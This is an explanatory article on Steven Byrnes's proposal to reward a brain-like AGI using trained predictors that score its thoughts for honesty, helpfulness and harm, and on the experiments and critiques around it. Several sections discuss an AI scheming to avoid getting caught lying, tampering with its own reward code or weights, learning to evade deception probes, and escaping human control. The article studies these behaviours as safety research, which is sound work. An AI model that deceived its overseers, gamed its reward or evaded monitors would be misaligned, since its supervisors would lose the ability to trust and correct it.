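# Steven Byrnes's proposal to build an AGI's reward function from trained Thought Assessors

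## The brain-like architecture that the proposal assumes

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a way for programmers to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI) a motivation of their choosing. They would train many small predictors, each scoring the AGI's current thought for one property, such as whether a plan involves being honest. Hand-written code would then combine the scores into a reward, the signal from which the AGI learns what to want. Byrnes set out the idea in the fourteenth of the fifteen posts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series he was still revising in 2026.

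Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean software that can figure things out and get things done the way adult humans, and groups of them, can. A brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would do this with learning algorithms similar to those the human brain runs within a lifetime.

Post 14 assumes that the programmers have already chosen the AGI's motivation, such as helping its supervisor or only wanting to design a better solar cell. Byrnes leaves that choice out of the series and asks how to install the chosen motivation. He calls this approach "Controlled AGI", a slightly misleading name because it doesn't involve restraining a machine that may be hostile. The alternative, which he calls "Social-instinct AGI", is to give the machine innate drives modelled on those behind human sympathy, guilt and friendship, and let its goals develop from them. He presents his ideas about Controlled AGI as brainstorming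 and says he can easily imagine someone changing his mind about almost any of them within an hour.

### Why fixed code cannot refer to honesty

Byrnes bases the design on a theory of the brain. The third post of the series, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain by whether each part learns its contents from scratch. The Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds rules that the genome specifies. For example, cold triggers goosebumps, and undernourishment triggers hunger and makes the subsystem start rewarding the cortex for finding food. It is called "Steering" because it also supplies the training signals for the rest of the brain. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run much the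 same learning algorithm but end up with different skills because different signals train them.

In this arrangement, the brainstem has no built-in way to recognise learned concepts. A mouse, for example, runs from a dark blob expanding overhead, which is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store the pattern, so evolution could not wire those neurons to the circuit for running away. Instead, the brainstem has its own, cruder visual system, which works well enough for blobs and snakes but cannot detect debt, popularity or soy sauce, because these exist for the brain only as learned concepts.

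An AGI programmer would run into the same difficulty. Something in the AGI's world-model, its large learned store of concepts and predictions, will correspond to honesty. But the concepts are unlabeled, so the programmer cannot refer to honesty by name in the reward code.

### One cycle, from thought to correction

In Byrnes's architecture, a set of predictors called Thought Assessors connects thoughts to fixed circuitry. Suppose someone at a desk thinks of going out for a sandwich. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, has produced this thought from the world-model, within limits set by current sensations and existing knowledge. The Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, take the Thought Generator's activity as input. Each has learned to predict one signal, such as salivation. Byrnes calls their combined outputs a scorecard, a short, standard list of numbers that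 fixed circuitry can use whatever the thought was about.

The Steering Subsystem applies its rules to the scorecard and to direct information about hunger, pain and taste. It then simultaneously triggers bodily reactions such as salivation, sends each assessor a training signal, and evaluates the thought as a whole. A good evaluation keeps the thought in place long enough to drive action, so the person stands up and leaves. If the evaluation is bad, the Steering Subsystem clears the thought and the Thought Generator produces another.

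The corrections are what make the scores meaningful. Let p(t) be the salivation assessor's output at time t, and s(t) the training signal that comes back. Learning adjusts the assessor so as to shrink the error

s(t + 0.3 seconds) − p(t),

where 0.3 seconds is just Byrnes's example of a short delay. Most of the time the fixed circuitry has no evidence of its own and returns the assessor's output unchanged, so that s = p. When it does have evidence, it substitutes another value. Food in a dry mouth pushes s up; prolonged salivation with no food pushes it down. As long as the thought stays the same and no substitution occurs, the error is zero and nothing changes. Over many meals the assessor therefore settles on a forecast of the next substitution, however far off that may be.

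Byrnes argues that this learning need not be slow, because concepts last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to link the idea with food. In the textbook method of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, information about an outcome moves back only one time step per attempt. Learning about a holiday planned a month ahead would then be hopelessly slow, since it is about ten million steps away. Byrnes's explanation is plausible, but he worked through the circuit in his head (his own version concerns digestive enzymes) and has not simulated it.

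For an AGI, Byrnes keeps the same architecture but removes the bodily signals. Programmers choose what the assessors predict, which can relate to safety, the task or making the AGI's thoughts legible to them. No sensor detects honesty the way a tongue detects food, so the corrections that train the assessors have to come from examples that people have labelled.

Byrnes considers having people judge the AGI's thoughts directly and finds it unworkable. An AGI running at human speed might think ten thoughts a second, and he expects real ones to run ten to a hundred times faster. The raw thoughts would also be patterns of activity that nobody can read. A person could grade the scorecard instead, but everyone already agrees that a high score for honesty is good, so code may as well do the grading.

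### Reward and valence

The fixed code computes reward. Valence is an estimate, learned from reward, of how good a thought or plan is. A person riding a bus to lunch has no food yet, and nothing in their body registers success. They stay on the bus because earlier lunches have given the thought of lunch a high valence. The first bite brings reward, which confirms or corrects the estimate.

Valence, which one of the Thought Assessors produces, thus plays roughly the role of a value function in reinforcement learning. A textbook value function estimates the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less, but Byrnes thinks the brain estimates something closer to the next reward alone. For example, people do not remember a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty. He doubts that the difference matters much for the overall picture. Since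 2024 he has called the learned estimate the "valence guess" and the Steering Subsystem's verdict, which he used to call reward, the "actual valence". The newer terms reflect that the verdict is often just the guess passed back, as with saliva.

The fixed code can also overrule the valence guess, sometimes using the outputs of other assessors. Suppose an animal has learned that a certain salty taste is unpleasant and is then deprived of salt. The valence guess is negative, but another assessor predicts salt and the hypothalamus detects a shortage, so the verdict is positive.

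Byrnes's proposal depends on reward being a function of scores given to thoughts. Most reinforcement learning computes reward from events in the outside world, such as points in a video game. A reward that depends on thoughts could in principle count against a plan to deceive before the AGI acts on it, while people who give reward by pressing a button can only punish the lies they catch. This protection requires accurate scores. If an AGI thinks of rewriting its own reward code and the thought happens to score well, the code will reward it, because the code uses only the scores and not the meaning of the thought.

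### What has to be true

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory as "a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". In the closing post, *Conclusion*, Byrnes calls his confidence in the neuroscience unjustifiable and says the series may belong in the garbage if he is wrong. How much of the proposal would fail depends on which claim is wrong.

The most disputed claim is that the cortex learns from scratch, the subject of the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a probabilistic program also assume more built-in structure than Byrnes does. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued in a lecture that "the brain comes mostly prepackaged". He pointed to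 newborn birds that imprint on a parent, and to the areas of the human brain specialised for faces and language, which are in much the same place in everyone.

Byrnes can accommodate some of this. He thinks the brainstem forces a newborn's attention onto faces and speech, which would give a learning cortex plenty of examples from which to learn to specialize in faces. He can also point to language models, which *Predictive Learning*, a text on computational cognitive neuroscience, says show beyond reasonable doubt that a learner can master language without significant innate knowledge. Their success is good evidence of what learning can do, but weaker evidence of what a child's brain does, because a language model trains on vastly more words than any child hears.

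If the modularists are right, the human brain is not a working example of the design. Evolution could have attached motives directly to inborn concepts, so the fact that people care about honesty would no longer be evidence that scorecards are enough to produce such caring. The design might still work in a machine. Engineers could build a system that learns its concepts from scratch, and they would still need some way to connect reward to those concepts.

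Byrnes also claims that all motivation, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from the fixed part. Critics reply that some of it comes from reason. Byrnes asks why, then, a hunger striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. One can ask the same question about any reason the striker gives, until the answer is that something simply feels good or bad. He also cites cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. His most useful argument here concerns MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward is permanently set to zero, it will produce random moves forever. This example shows less about people than about machines, but the proposal concerns machines. If the claim were false for them, an AGI might acquire its goals from somewhere else even if programmers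 wrote a perfect reward function.

The proposal also requires that future AGI be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program uses learned predictions about the world to make plans and learns from reward which outcomes to seek. The source code must contain a slot for the reward function. Byrnes expects programmers to fill the slot with nearly anything, including a drive to raise a company's bank balance, a drive to invent solar cells, or a drive to "do whatever my supervisor wants", though he notes that no one knows how to implement the last. He puts the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for the series to be very relevant at well over 50%. In a talk, *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*, he conceded that his work may be of little use if AGI turns out to be something other than model-based reinforcement learning. For example, an automated search that imitated evolution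 might produce an AGI that is one large black box, and its makers would probably be unable to find the reward function, let alone choose it.

Byrnes also assumes that the AGI keeps learning after deployment. A person who couldn't do this would have complete amnesia for new events, and he doubts that a system with the same limitation could count as AGI. The proposal would benefit if he were wrong, because a world-model that keeps growing can drift away from the concepts the assessors learned to recognise.

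### Do language models make the proposal unnecessary?

Before chatbots, people who worried about AI often feared that a machine would follow its instructions literally and ruin everything else. Many researchers now consider that fear outdated. A language model asked for help making paperclips responds much as a sensible person would. If plain English is enough to convey what people want, then thousands of labelled predictors look like an elaborate solution to a problem that no longer exists.

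In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes replies that this good sense comes from imitation. In the first and largest phase of training, a language model learns to predict human text, and its prediction that the next letter is "a" directly becomes the output "a". Nothing comparable happens in a brain. People need a motive to copy or avoid what they see others do. Someone who sees a friend skateboarding may take it up, but may avoid it if the skateboarder is an enemy. Language models pick up human habits along with human words, whereas a brain-like AGI that saw people being kind would learn only that people are sometimes kind. Whether it wanted to be kind would depend on its reward function, which programmers write in code.

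Byrnes illustrates how much imitation contributes with an example he admits is invented. An untrained model has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. Learning to predict text raises this to 0.1%, training on ratings from people or other models raises it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Measured in bits, the first step accounts for about 156 of the total of 164. Byrnes's rule of thumb is that imitation explains 99% of what current models can do. Measuring in bits makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because most of those 156 bits come from learning to produce intelligible mathematics at all. For anyone who wants the proof, the increase from 0.1% to 30% may matter more.

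Byrnes accepts that training on checkable problems could come to outweigh imitation in language models. Such training selects for success by whatever means, and he cites reports from heavy users that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. If this training did outweigh imitation, he would worry about language models much as he worries about brain-like AGI.

Byrnes also doubts that language models will become AGI. In his 2026 revisions he writes that they fall "wildly, comically short" of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and that they cannot really figure things out beyond what humans have done. Both are judgements about systems that change within months, and his argument depends more on the second. Models could remain unable to run a company for years and still have ideas of their own. If a model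 regularly produced ideas that no human would have written in similar circumstances, imitation would explain them poorly, and the case for expecting a different kind of AGI would weaken.

If AGI develops from language models, it may not need Byrnes's particular architecture. But that would not show that imitation makes language models safe. The more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less imitation explains it, and the more their developers have to decide what to reward. Language models also have no Thought Assessors unless someone adds them.

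## Choosing the Thought Assessors and combining their scores

### What the assessors would score

For safety, Byrnes lists six properties of a thought or plan that assessors could score:

- The AGI is being helpful.
- It isn't manipulating its own learning process, code or motivation.
- It isn't deceiving or manipulating anyone.
- Nobody gets hurt.
- The plan follows human norms or, more generally, is something an ethical human would plausibly do.
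- The plan is "low impact", as human common sense would judge it.

Helpfulness alone might be enough, an idea Byrnes connects with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An AGI that really wanted to help its supervisor would have little reason to lie to them or to rewrite its own motives against their wishes. Byrnes lists the other five for extra protection and because separate scores give programmers something to adjust. The hand-written reward code contains the weights, so programmers could increase the weight on honesty while the AGI was running. He compares this to steering a car, but admits that the comparison is imperfect because a driver can see where the car is going. He also admits that he has no good plan for using the feature, and he agreed with a reader that an AGI with goals for the future would want to take control of the weights itself.

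Byrnes gives tampering and deception their own assessors because he considers them dangerous and especially likely. Whatever an AGI's goals are, it will usually achieve them better by stopping people from changing them and by misleading anyone who might interfere.

The "ethical human" assessor is meant to catch strange solutions that programmers did not foresee. If they penalise one harmful strategy, an AGI may move to the most similar strategy that they forgot to penalise, and no list of forbidden acts will be complete. Scoring plans by their resemblance to ethical conduct works more like a list of permitted acts, so a bizarre plan that nobody thought to ban would score badly because it resembles nothing in the examples. The assessor compares thoughts with examples it has seen and does not search the wording of a rule for loopholes, which answers the objection that an ethical human under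 alien mind control might do anything. Byrnes still doesn't expect this assessor to work on its own. It may also give low scores to real inventions, because they resemble little that anyone has done before.

The task assessors score what people built the AGI to do. Examples are "this plan will lead to a better solar panel design" and "this plan will lead to my supervisor becoming fabulously rich". Byrnes says a reward based on these alone would obviously be catastrophic. They might be acceptable together with the safety scores, if the AGI could think only thoughts that match both "I am being helpful" and "there will be less global warming". He isn't sure the task assessors are needed, because a helpful AGI whose supervisor cares about global warming would work on it anyway.

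For interpretability, Byrnes suggests one assessor for every word in the dictionary, about 30,000, from "this thought has something to do with AARDVARK" to ZOOPLANKTON. Labels might also come from Cyc, a database of hundreds of thousands of concepts that people have entered by hand. The compute required depends on how accurate each assessor has to be. Byrnes thinks that the brain's valence assessor uses orders of magnitude more neurons than the one for salivation and is far more accurate as a result. He hopes that 30,000 assessors that each use little compute would add only about 1% to the AGI's total, but says he doesn't know.

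Programmers would use these 30,000 outputs for debugging, testing and monitoring, and the reward code would ignore them. Byrnes doesn't spell this out, but the readings are more likely to stay accurate this way, because an AGI can't earn reward by changing its thoughts to raise or lower the AARDVARK score.

### From many scores to one reward

The reward code has to turn the safety and task scores into a single number. If the scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the simplest reward is their sum,

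R = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

Byrnes calls this "probably-bad". A plan could do terribly on nearly every safety score and still win because one score was astronomically high. He would rather pass each score through a function f with strongly diminishing returns, so that

R = f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ),

and perhaps also require some scores to reach an acceptable minimum. He leaves the details open and refers to existing research on "scalarization", which means reducing several objectives to one number.

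This example shows what each device adds. Its numbers are invented and do not come from Byrnes. An AGI is comparing three plans for a solar panel. The task score can go above 1 because there is no obvious limit to how good a design can seem.

| Plan | Honesty | No harm | Helpfulness | Task | Plain sum | Sum with each score capped at 1 | All safety scores at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
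| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 6.85 | 2.85 | No |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | No |

B, a thoroughly dishonest plan with a spectacular panel, has the highest plain sum. Capping each score at 1, an extreme form of diminishing returns, removes most of the panel's benefit, and B drops to last place. C then comes first, because its small advantages on the other three scores still make up for its poor honesty. A floor of 0.5 on the safety scores prevents other scores from making up for poor honesty and leaves only A. But the floor would also reject an excellent plan that scored 0.49 on one of them, and if every plan fell short, the AGI wouldn't be willing to do anything.

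Developers of language models sometimes multiply scores instead. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training on the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score. Multiplying heavily penalises any score close to zero. With the task score capped at 1, B gets 0.04, but C still scores higher than A, by 0.40 to 0.39. The paper's results include similar trades, since the gains often came from more helpful answers, with safety about the same or slightly lower.

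Now suppose the honesty assessor mistakenly gives C a score of 0.9. C passes the floor and wins with a total of 3.9. Its product also rises to 0.9, far above A's. No combination rule can correct for a bad assessor. Overlapping assessors may help, since a plan that the honesty assessor overrates might still score badly on what an ethical human would do. They help less if they learned from similar examples and make similar mistakes. An AGI that considers thousands of plans will also tend to choose those whose scores are most inflated by error.

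### Why Byrnes wants reward to depend on thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a "behaviorist" reward function, one that depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, would eventually produce an AGI that only pretends to cooperate. Rewarding an AGI for its actions would be simpler than rewarding it for its thoughts, because people can see only the actions. The usual way of refining chatbots is behaviorist, because a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores only the chatbot's text.

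Supervisors will miss some of an AGI's lies, and a few of those will benefit the AGI. Its experience will then fit "don't get caught lying" better than "don't lie", and learning will gradually favour the first motive. Byrnes doubts that the AGI would stay honest just because "don't lie" is the simpler rule. If MuZero can learn that touching a Pac-Man ghost is bad except when the ghost turns blue, a far more capable system can learn that breaking rules is bad except when nobody will notice.

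Programmers could set traps, giving the AGI fake opportunities to misbehave and penalising it when it takes one. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but not as a way to instil honesty. A prisoner whom guards have caught and harshly punished several times still wants to escape, but has learned which attempts fail. If a riot leaves the front door open and a bus waiting outside, he will get on the bus.

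Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often misses the strategy that would earn the most reward. The argument also concerns what an AGI would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, which is hard to test by watching its behaviour.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares the AGI with himself. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens, and no one on Earth would ever know. He would refuse, because thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad as immediately as stubbing a toe does. Secrecy doesn't remove this penalty, because the thought itself triggers it. An AGI with a good honesty assessor would similarly be penalised when it considered a lie that nobody could detect.

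Byrnes therefore considers rewards based on thoughts necessary but not sufficient for any AGI that learns by reinforcement. Curiosity, for instance, is one such reward, and he believes it makes misalignment worse. When a reader asked whether his argument against behaviorist rewards would also defeat any imperfect reward based on thoughts, he agreed that it applies to at least some of them.

That concession matters for the Thought Assessors because they are imperfect classifiers. Byrnes warns that classifiers often give strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs and that reinforcement learning will find and exploit these. An AGI whose honesty assessor missed certain lies could learn to favour those lies, just as one supervised by people could learn to favour lies they miss. The assessors have an advantage over human supervisors only if it is harder for an AGI to plan a lie without thinking of it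 as a lie than to hide one from people. In December 2025, Byrnes wrote in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that there was still "no good solution" and that people were thinking too narrowly about what reward functions could look like. His companion glossary, *Reward Function Design*, calls the alternative to behaviorist rewards "interpretability-based".

### Could the AGI fool itself into high scores?

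If reward depends on thoughts, an AGI might try to earn it by deceiving itself. Once it believed its plans were honest, its honesty score would go up with no change in its conduct.

Byrnes has answered a version of this objection, in which an AGI that values human flourishing might make itself believe that humans were flourishing when they weren't, or that "human flourishing" was another term for hydrogen. He thinks it wouldn't, and compares it to someone who loves the moon and hears that a supervillain is about to blow it up. That person wouldn't train himself to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to his ceiling. Doing so would take a plan, and he would reject the plan because he would judge it by his present values and it does nothing to save the moon.

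A commenter replied that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their arms look muscular. People who value peace and harmony often avoid every argument, which makes their conflicts harder to resolve. Pointing out the mistake may not help, because the person judges the criticism by the same shallow values. The rule meant to prevent self-deception can therefore preserve it. For example, someone who already counts the paper circle as the moon sees the real one as a distant rock that is much harder to protect, so changing his mind would seem to leave him worse off.

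Byrnes rejected the bodybuilding example, arguing that a person may simply want strange-looking arms. But he accepted that the peace-and-harmony example is at least partly a real failure, and that it could happen in an AGI even if programmers followed all his instructions.

His reply works better against deliberate self-deception than against self-deception that nobody plans. Byrnes points out that thinking about a situation involves attending to some aspects and ignoring others, so the same future can seem more or less appealing depending on how one thinks about it. Leaving a defect out of a sales pitch might score badly as "hiding the defect" and well as "keeping the message simple". If the second description earns reward, the AGI will get into the habit of using it. Byrnes also gave his reply about a different scheme, in which programmers set the AGI's main value once and then largely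 stop reward from changing it. Habits like this have more opportunity to form when reward keeps shaping the AGI's desires.

### Experiments with rewards from internal features

No one can test the proposal on a brain-like AGI, but researchers can partially test it on language models. While a model produces text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, which carry information about many abstract concepts. A small classifier called a probe can learn to detect one of these concepts, much as a Thought Assessor would. Researchers have mostly used probes for monitoring, but in 2026 several groups used activations in training.

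Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these experiments, described in *Features as Rewards*, at the interpretability company Goodfire. They wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers used the results to train one probe that locates claims and another that estimates whether a claim is false. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

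After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. It kept its probes running and chose the best of 32 attempts at each repair. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting repairs mid-answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of the benefit did not depend on the training, since the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted repairs.

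The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without the inserted repairs, against 63.6 for the original, so it didn't get its result by saying less. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. But the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Much the same Gemini set-up supplied both the training labels and the final grades, although Prasad and colleagues also checked samples by hand.

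To make it harder for Gemma to learn to evade the probes, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Those activations depend only on the text, and Gemma's own activations during training had no effect on the reward. The reward was therefore still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition, unlike the one he proposes. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the task was easier than evading the probes, but say that more training might change this.

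Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, came closer to rewarding thoughts. They trained two small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to resist prompts designed to elicit harmful content. One part of the reward measured whether the model's activations at the end of its reasoning were closer to those typical of safe reasoning or of unsafe reasoning. A second part scored the safety of the final answer, and a third rewarded agreement between those two scores. The total was a weighted sum, the kind of rule Byrnes distrusts, but each part had a fixed maximum, which works like the cap in the example above.

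On one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average harmfulness score across reasoning and answers fell from 0.524 to 0.099. It fell only to 0.353 when Luo and colleagues left out the part of the reward based on closeness to safe reasoning, so rewarding internal features did contribute. But GPT-4o graded the written reasoning, which may not reveal everything in the activations. Luo and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that training will not settle on a model whose internal and external safety scores are far apart, but they don't prove that the internal score is right.

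Most other work of this kind aims to improve reasoning. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its correct solutions to a problem have similar activations. *SAEPO* (2026) uses internal features only to decide which words in an answer deserve credit, and leaves the reward for a correct answer unchanged. None of these experiments combines a broad set of safety scores with minimum thresholds, so Byrnes's full proposal appears untested.

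According to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, from the research group FAR.AI, training against a deception detector can leave a model honest or teach it to deceive in ways that evade the detector. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a related finding by Taufeeque and colleagues about models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. After the training, probes for that kind of cheating could still tell hacked code from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse. Byrnes's honesty assessor would have to detect deception in general, because programmers can't know in advance what an AGI might lie about.

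## Training the assessors on labelled examples

### From labelled videos to frozen assessors

An honesty assessor has to learn what deception is from examples that people have labelled, and Byrnes suggests taking these examples from YouTube videos. People would mark, moment by moment, which assessors should be active. For example, if Alice tells Bob that the car she is selling him has never been in an accident, and the labeller knows that it has, the labeller would mark that moment as deception.

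The label corrects the assessor's score for whatever the AGI is thinking at that moment, just as food does in the salivation circuit. If the AGI misses Alice's lie because it is paying attention to the car, it will attach the label to the wrong thought. The method can only work once the AGI understands people well enough to follow the plot.

When the AGI is ready for real work, programmers would turn off the labelled videos and freeze the assessors by setting their error signals to zero, so that they keep scoring thoughts but stop learning. Without the freeze, the fixed code would return each assessor's own output as its training signal a fraction of a second late, and every score would keep drifting towards the score of whatever thought came next.

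Byrnes isn't sure that freezing the assessors would work, because the world-model keeps changing after they stop learning. The AGI might have to go back to labelled videos from time to time to update the assessors.

The simplest version of the scheme has a single assessor, trained on videos that people have labelled for "this plan will lead to human flourishing". The reward depends only on the assessor's score. In 2024 Byrnes was "pretty optimistic" that programmers could manage this technically, but by January 2026 he had weakened this to "pretty plausible". He worries more about what a powerful AGI would do with the resulting desire once the world no longer resembled the videos.

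### The first-person problem

Videos show how other people behave, but programmers want to influence how the AGI behaves. After watching Alice deceive Bob, an AGI might come to dislike deceiving people, or it might come to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes would congratulate the owner of the first AGI, but he would beg the owner of the second to shut it down before it escaped and killed everyone.

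The difference is so large because the second AGI has a goal about the whole world. People lie often, and a capable machine that wanted less lying could watch everyone, control what they said, or get rid of them. It could also lie whenever doing so would prevent several other lies. The first AGI can satisfy its preference by not lying, so the preference gives it no reason to seek power over anyone. Byrnes uses the term "first-person problem" for the task of turning examples of other people's conduct into a preference about the AGI's own.

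Byrnes wants early AGIs to regard "a bad thing happened and it's my fault" as much worse than "a bad thing happened". He expects such an AGI to be cautious and to do nothing when in doubt. He wants this even though he dislikes how concern with one's own part in events makes people jockey for credit, dodge blame and excuse themselves for harm they merely allowed. Some people might prefer an AGI that cared only about outcomes for that reason.

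An AGI might try to escape blame by acting through others, but Byrnes thinks the human notion of fault already covers this fairly well. If he built a bank-robbing robot and it robbed a bank, blaming the robot would not convince anyone, including himself. A more serious drawback is that an AGI like this might stand by during a disaster it could have prevented. Byrnes seems willing to accept that risk until there are "super-reliable 12th-generation AGIs".

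One way to solve the first-person problem would be to edit the AGI's thoughts. Byrnes sketches how in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), the last post in a series about how people picture their own minds, which he wrote partly to answer this question. Suppose that while the AGI watches Alice help Bob, researchers find a structure in its world-model with the form "X is helping Y". They could replace Alice with the AGI itself and Bob with its supervisor, then make the resulting thought attractive to the AGI. For this to work, the AGI would have to represent itself roughly as people do, as someone inside who wants things and makes decisions. Researchers would also need good interpretability tools to work out what the network's internal activity represents. In 2026 Byrnes called the idea vague and had little hope that it would work.

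People acquire new desires without anyone editing their brains. When everyone in a group of friends starts wearing green lipstick, one of them may soon want to wear it too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes traces such desires to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant when people we admire think well of us. Programmers could build a similar drive into an AGI and choose whom it admires.

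But suppose they chose a supervisor called Hugh. He might sometimes approve of the AGI when honesty wasn't involved, but every case would involve him expressing approval, so the AGI could easily learn to care about coming across as honest. Byrnes now prefers to start from a different human trait, an innate dislike of being confused. He thinks that in some people, including himself, this grows into pride in telling others the truth. He is still unsure of the mechanism, and the idea belongs more to his Social-instinct path than to labelled videos.

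If nothing else works, programmers could let the AGI act and label what it does. Byrnes calls this "scary". The actions may be dangerous, and people can label only the lies they notice, so the labels do not distinguish being dishonest from getting caught. Behaviorist rewards have the same weakness, and scoring thoughts does not fix it if the labels come from watching behaviour. Byrnes wonders whether an AGI that wanted both to be honest and to avoid getting caught would be good enough, but considers even that risky.

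One reader suggested showing the AGI labelled videos of itself that call it by a name such as "AI Joe". It would learn that it was Joe much as people learn who they are from how their friends describe them. This might settle whose conduct the labels refer to. However, the reader defined honesty as whatever people watching Joe would call honest, so a lie that fooled all of them would count as honest.

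### Learning the wrong concept

Programmers can also misidentify concepts that have nothing to do with the AGI's own conduct. Suppose they look for "human flourishing" by recording which neurons are active when a character in a video says those words. The neurons might represent flourishing, but they might instead represent someone saying the words "human flourishing", or someone saying them in a YouTube video. An AGI that wanted people to say the words might fill the world with people repeating them.

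More varied examples would rule out some mistakes, such as an assessor that responds to talk of human flourishing rather than to flourishing itself. The examples could include a dictator's speech about human flourishing played over footage of a famine, and a silent film of a village festival, which shows something closer to flourishing without mentioning it. But no example can rule out the concept "a scene that the labellers would mark as flourishing". That concept fits every label, including the mistaken ones, so it fits the data better than the intended concept does.

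John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, discussed this danger in 2020. He hoped that adding noise to the training would favour the intended concept, because he thought it simpler than a detailed model of how people produced the labels. Byrnes doubts that simplicity would help here, as he does in the case of lying. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he points out that "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes.

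Before relying on a candidate concept, Byrnes would have researchers check it by studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. He also thinks it especially important that the AGI regard the real world as real and YouTube videos as videos. The AGI may need some training in a robot body to learn this, and a careful developer who included that training could fall behind competitors who skipped it.

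These checks depend on interpretability, but Byrnes doubts that it can be relied on much. He describes a hypothetical world-model with ten million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections of the form "node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209". That connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody reading the model would know. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such nodes, and he knows of no way to tell from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people.

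The world-model would also keep changing. Inspecting every edit would be as unworkable as having people judge every thought. If developers paused the AGI to study the model whenever their understanding went out of date, a rival firm running 100,000 copies at full speed would overtake them. The reader replied that a brain-like world-model should at least be easier to understand than other designs. Byrnes answered that being easier doesn't make the problem manageable, just as a 100-kilometre asteroid may be easier to survive than a 150-kilometre one but would still kill everyone.

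Byrnes's objections are strongest against reading every thought an AGI has. Checking a single concept once before deployment is a much smaller job, because researchers can take as long as they like and don't need to understand most of the model.

### Setting the valence by hand

If researchers can find the right concept, they may not need a reward function to make the AGI want it. In 2023 Byrnes published a simpler variant of his proposal, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, in which programmers edit the AGI to give that concept a very high valence. He says he has no strong reason to think this wouldn't lead to a good future, but he doesn't claim that it would.

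Byrnes explains the edit with an analogy. A teenager hears the person she admires most say that the moon is awesome, and she becomes a moon fan. She gazes at it, collects moon-themed trading cards and volunteers when NASA wants people to go there. The change in her feelings about one concept affected every thought that contained it, so nobody had to reward her separately for each activity.

As a rough model, Byrnes treats the valence of a thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

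V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The thought of a moon poster, for example, includes "the moon", "a poster on the wall" and "a white circle on a black background". Each part's weight depends on what the person is attending to. If the valence of "the moon" rises from 0 to 10 and it has a weight of one half in the thought, the valence of the poster thought rises by 5. The model has exceptions, since a moon fan hates a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon even though that thought also includes "the moon". Byrnes thinks this is because the moon is first present in the thought and then absent, but he leaves the details open.

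For the AGI, Byrnes replaces the moon with "human flourishing", a concept that any system exposed to a lot of human language will have learned. The method needs a target that exists in the world-model as a single concept and resembles recognisable situations. He rejects "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, because he has no idea what a world matching it would look like.

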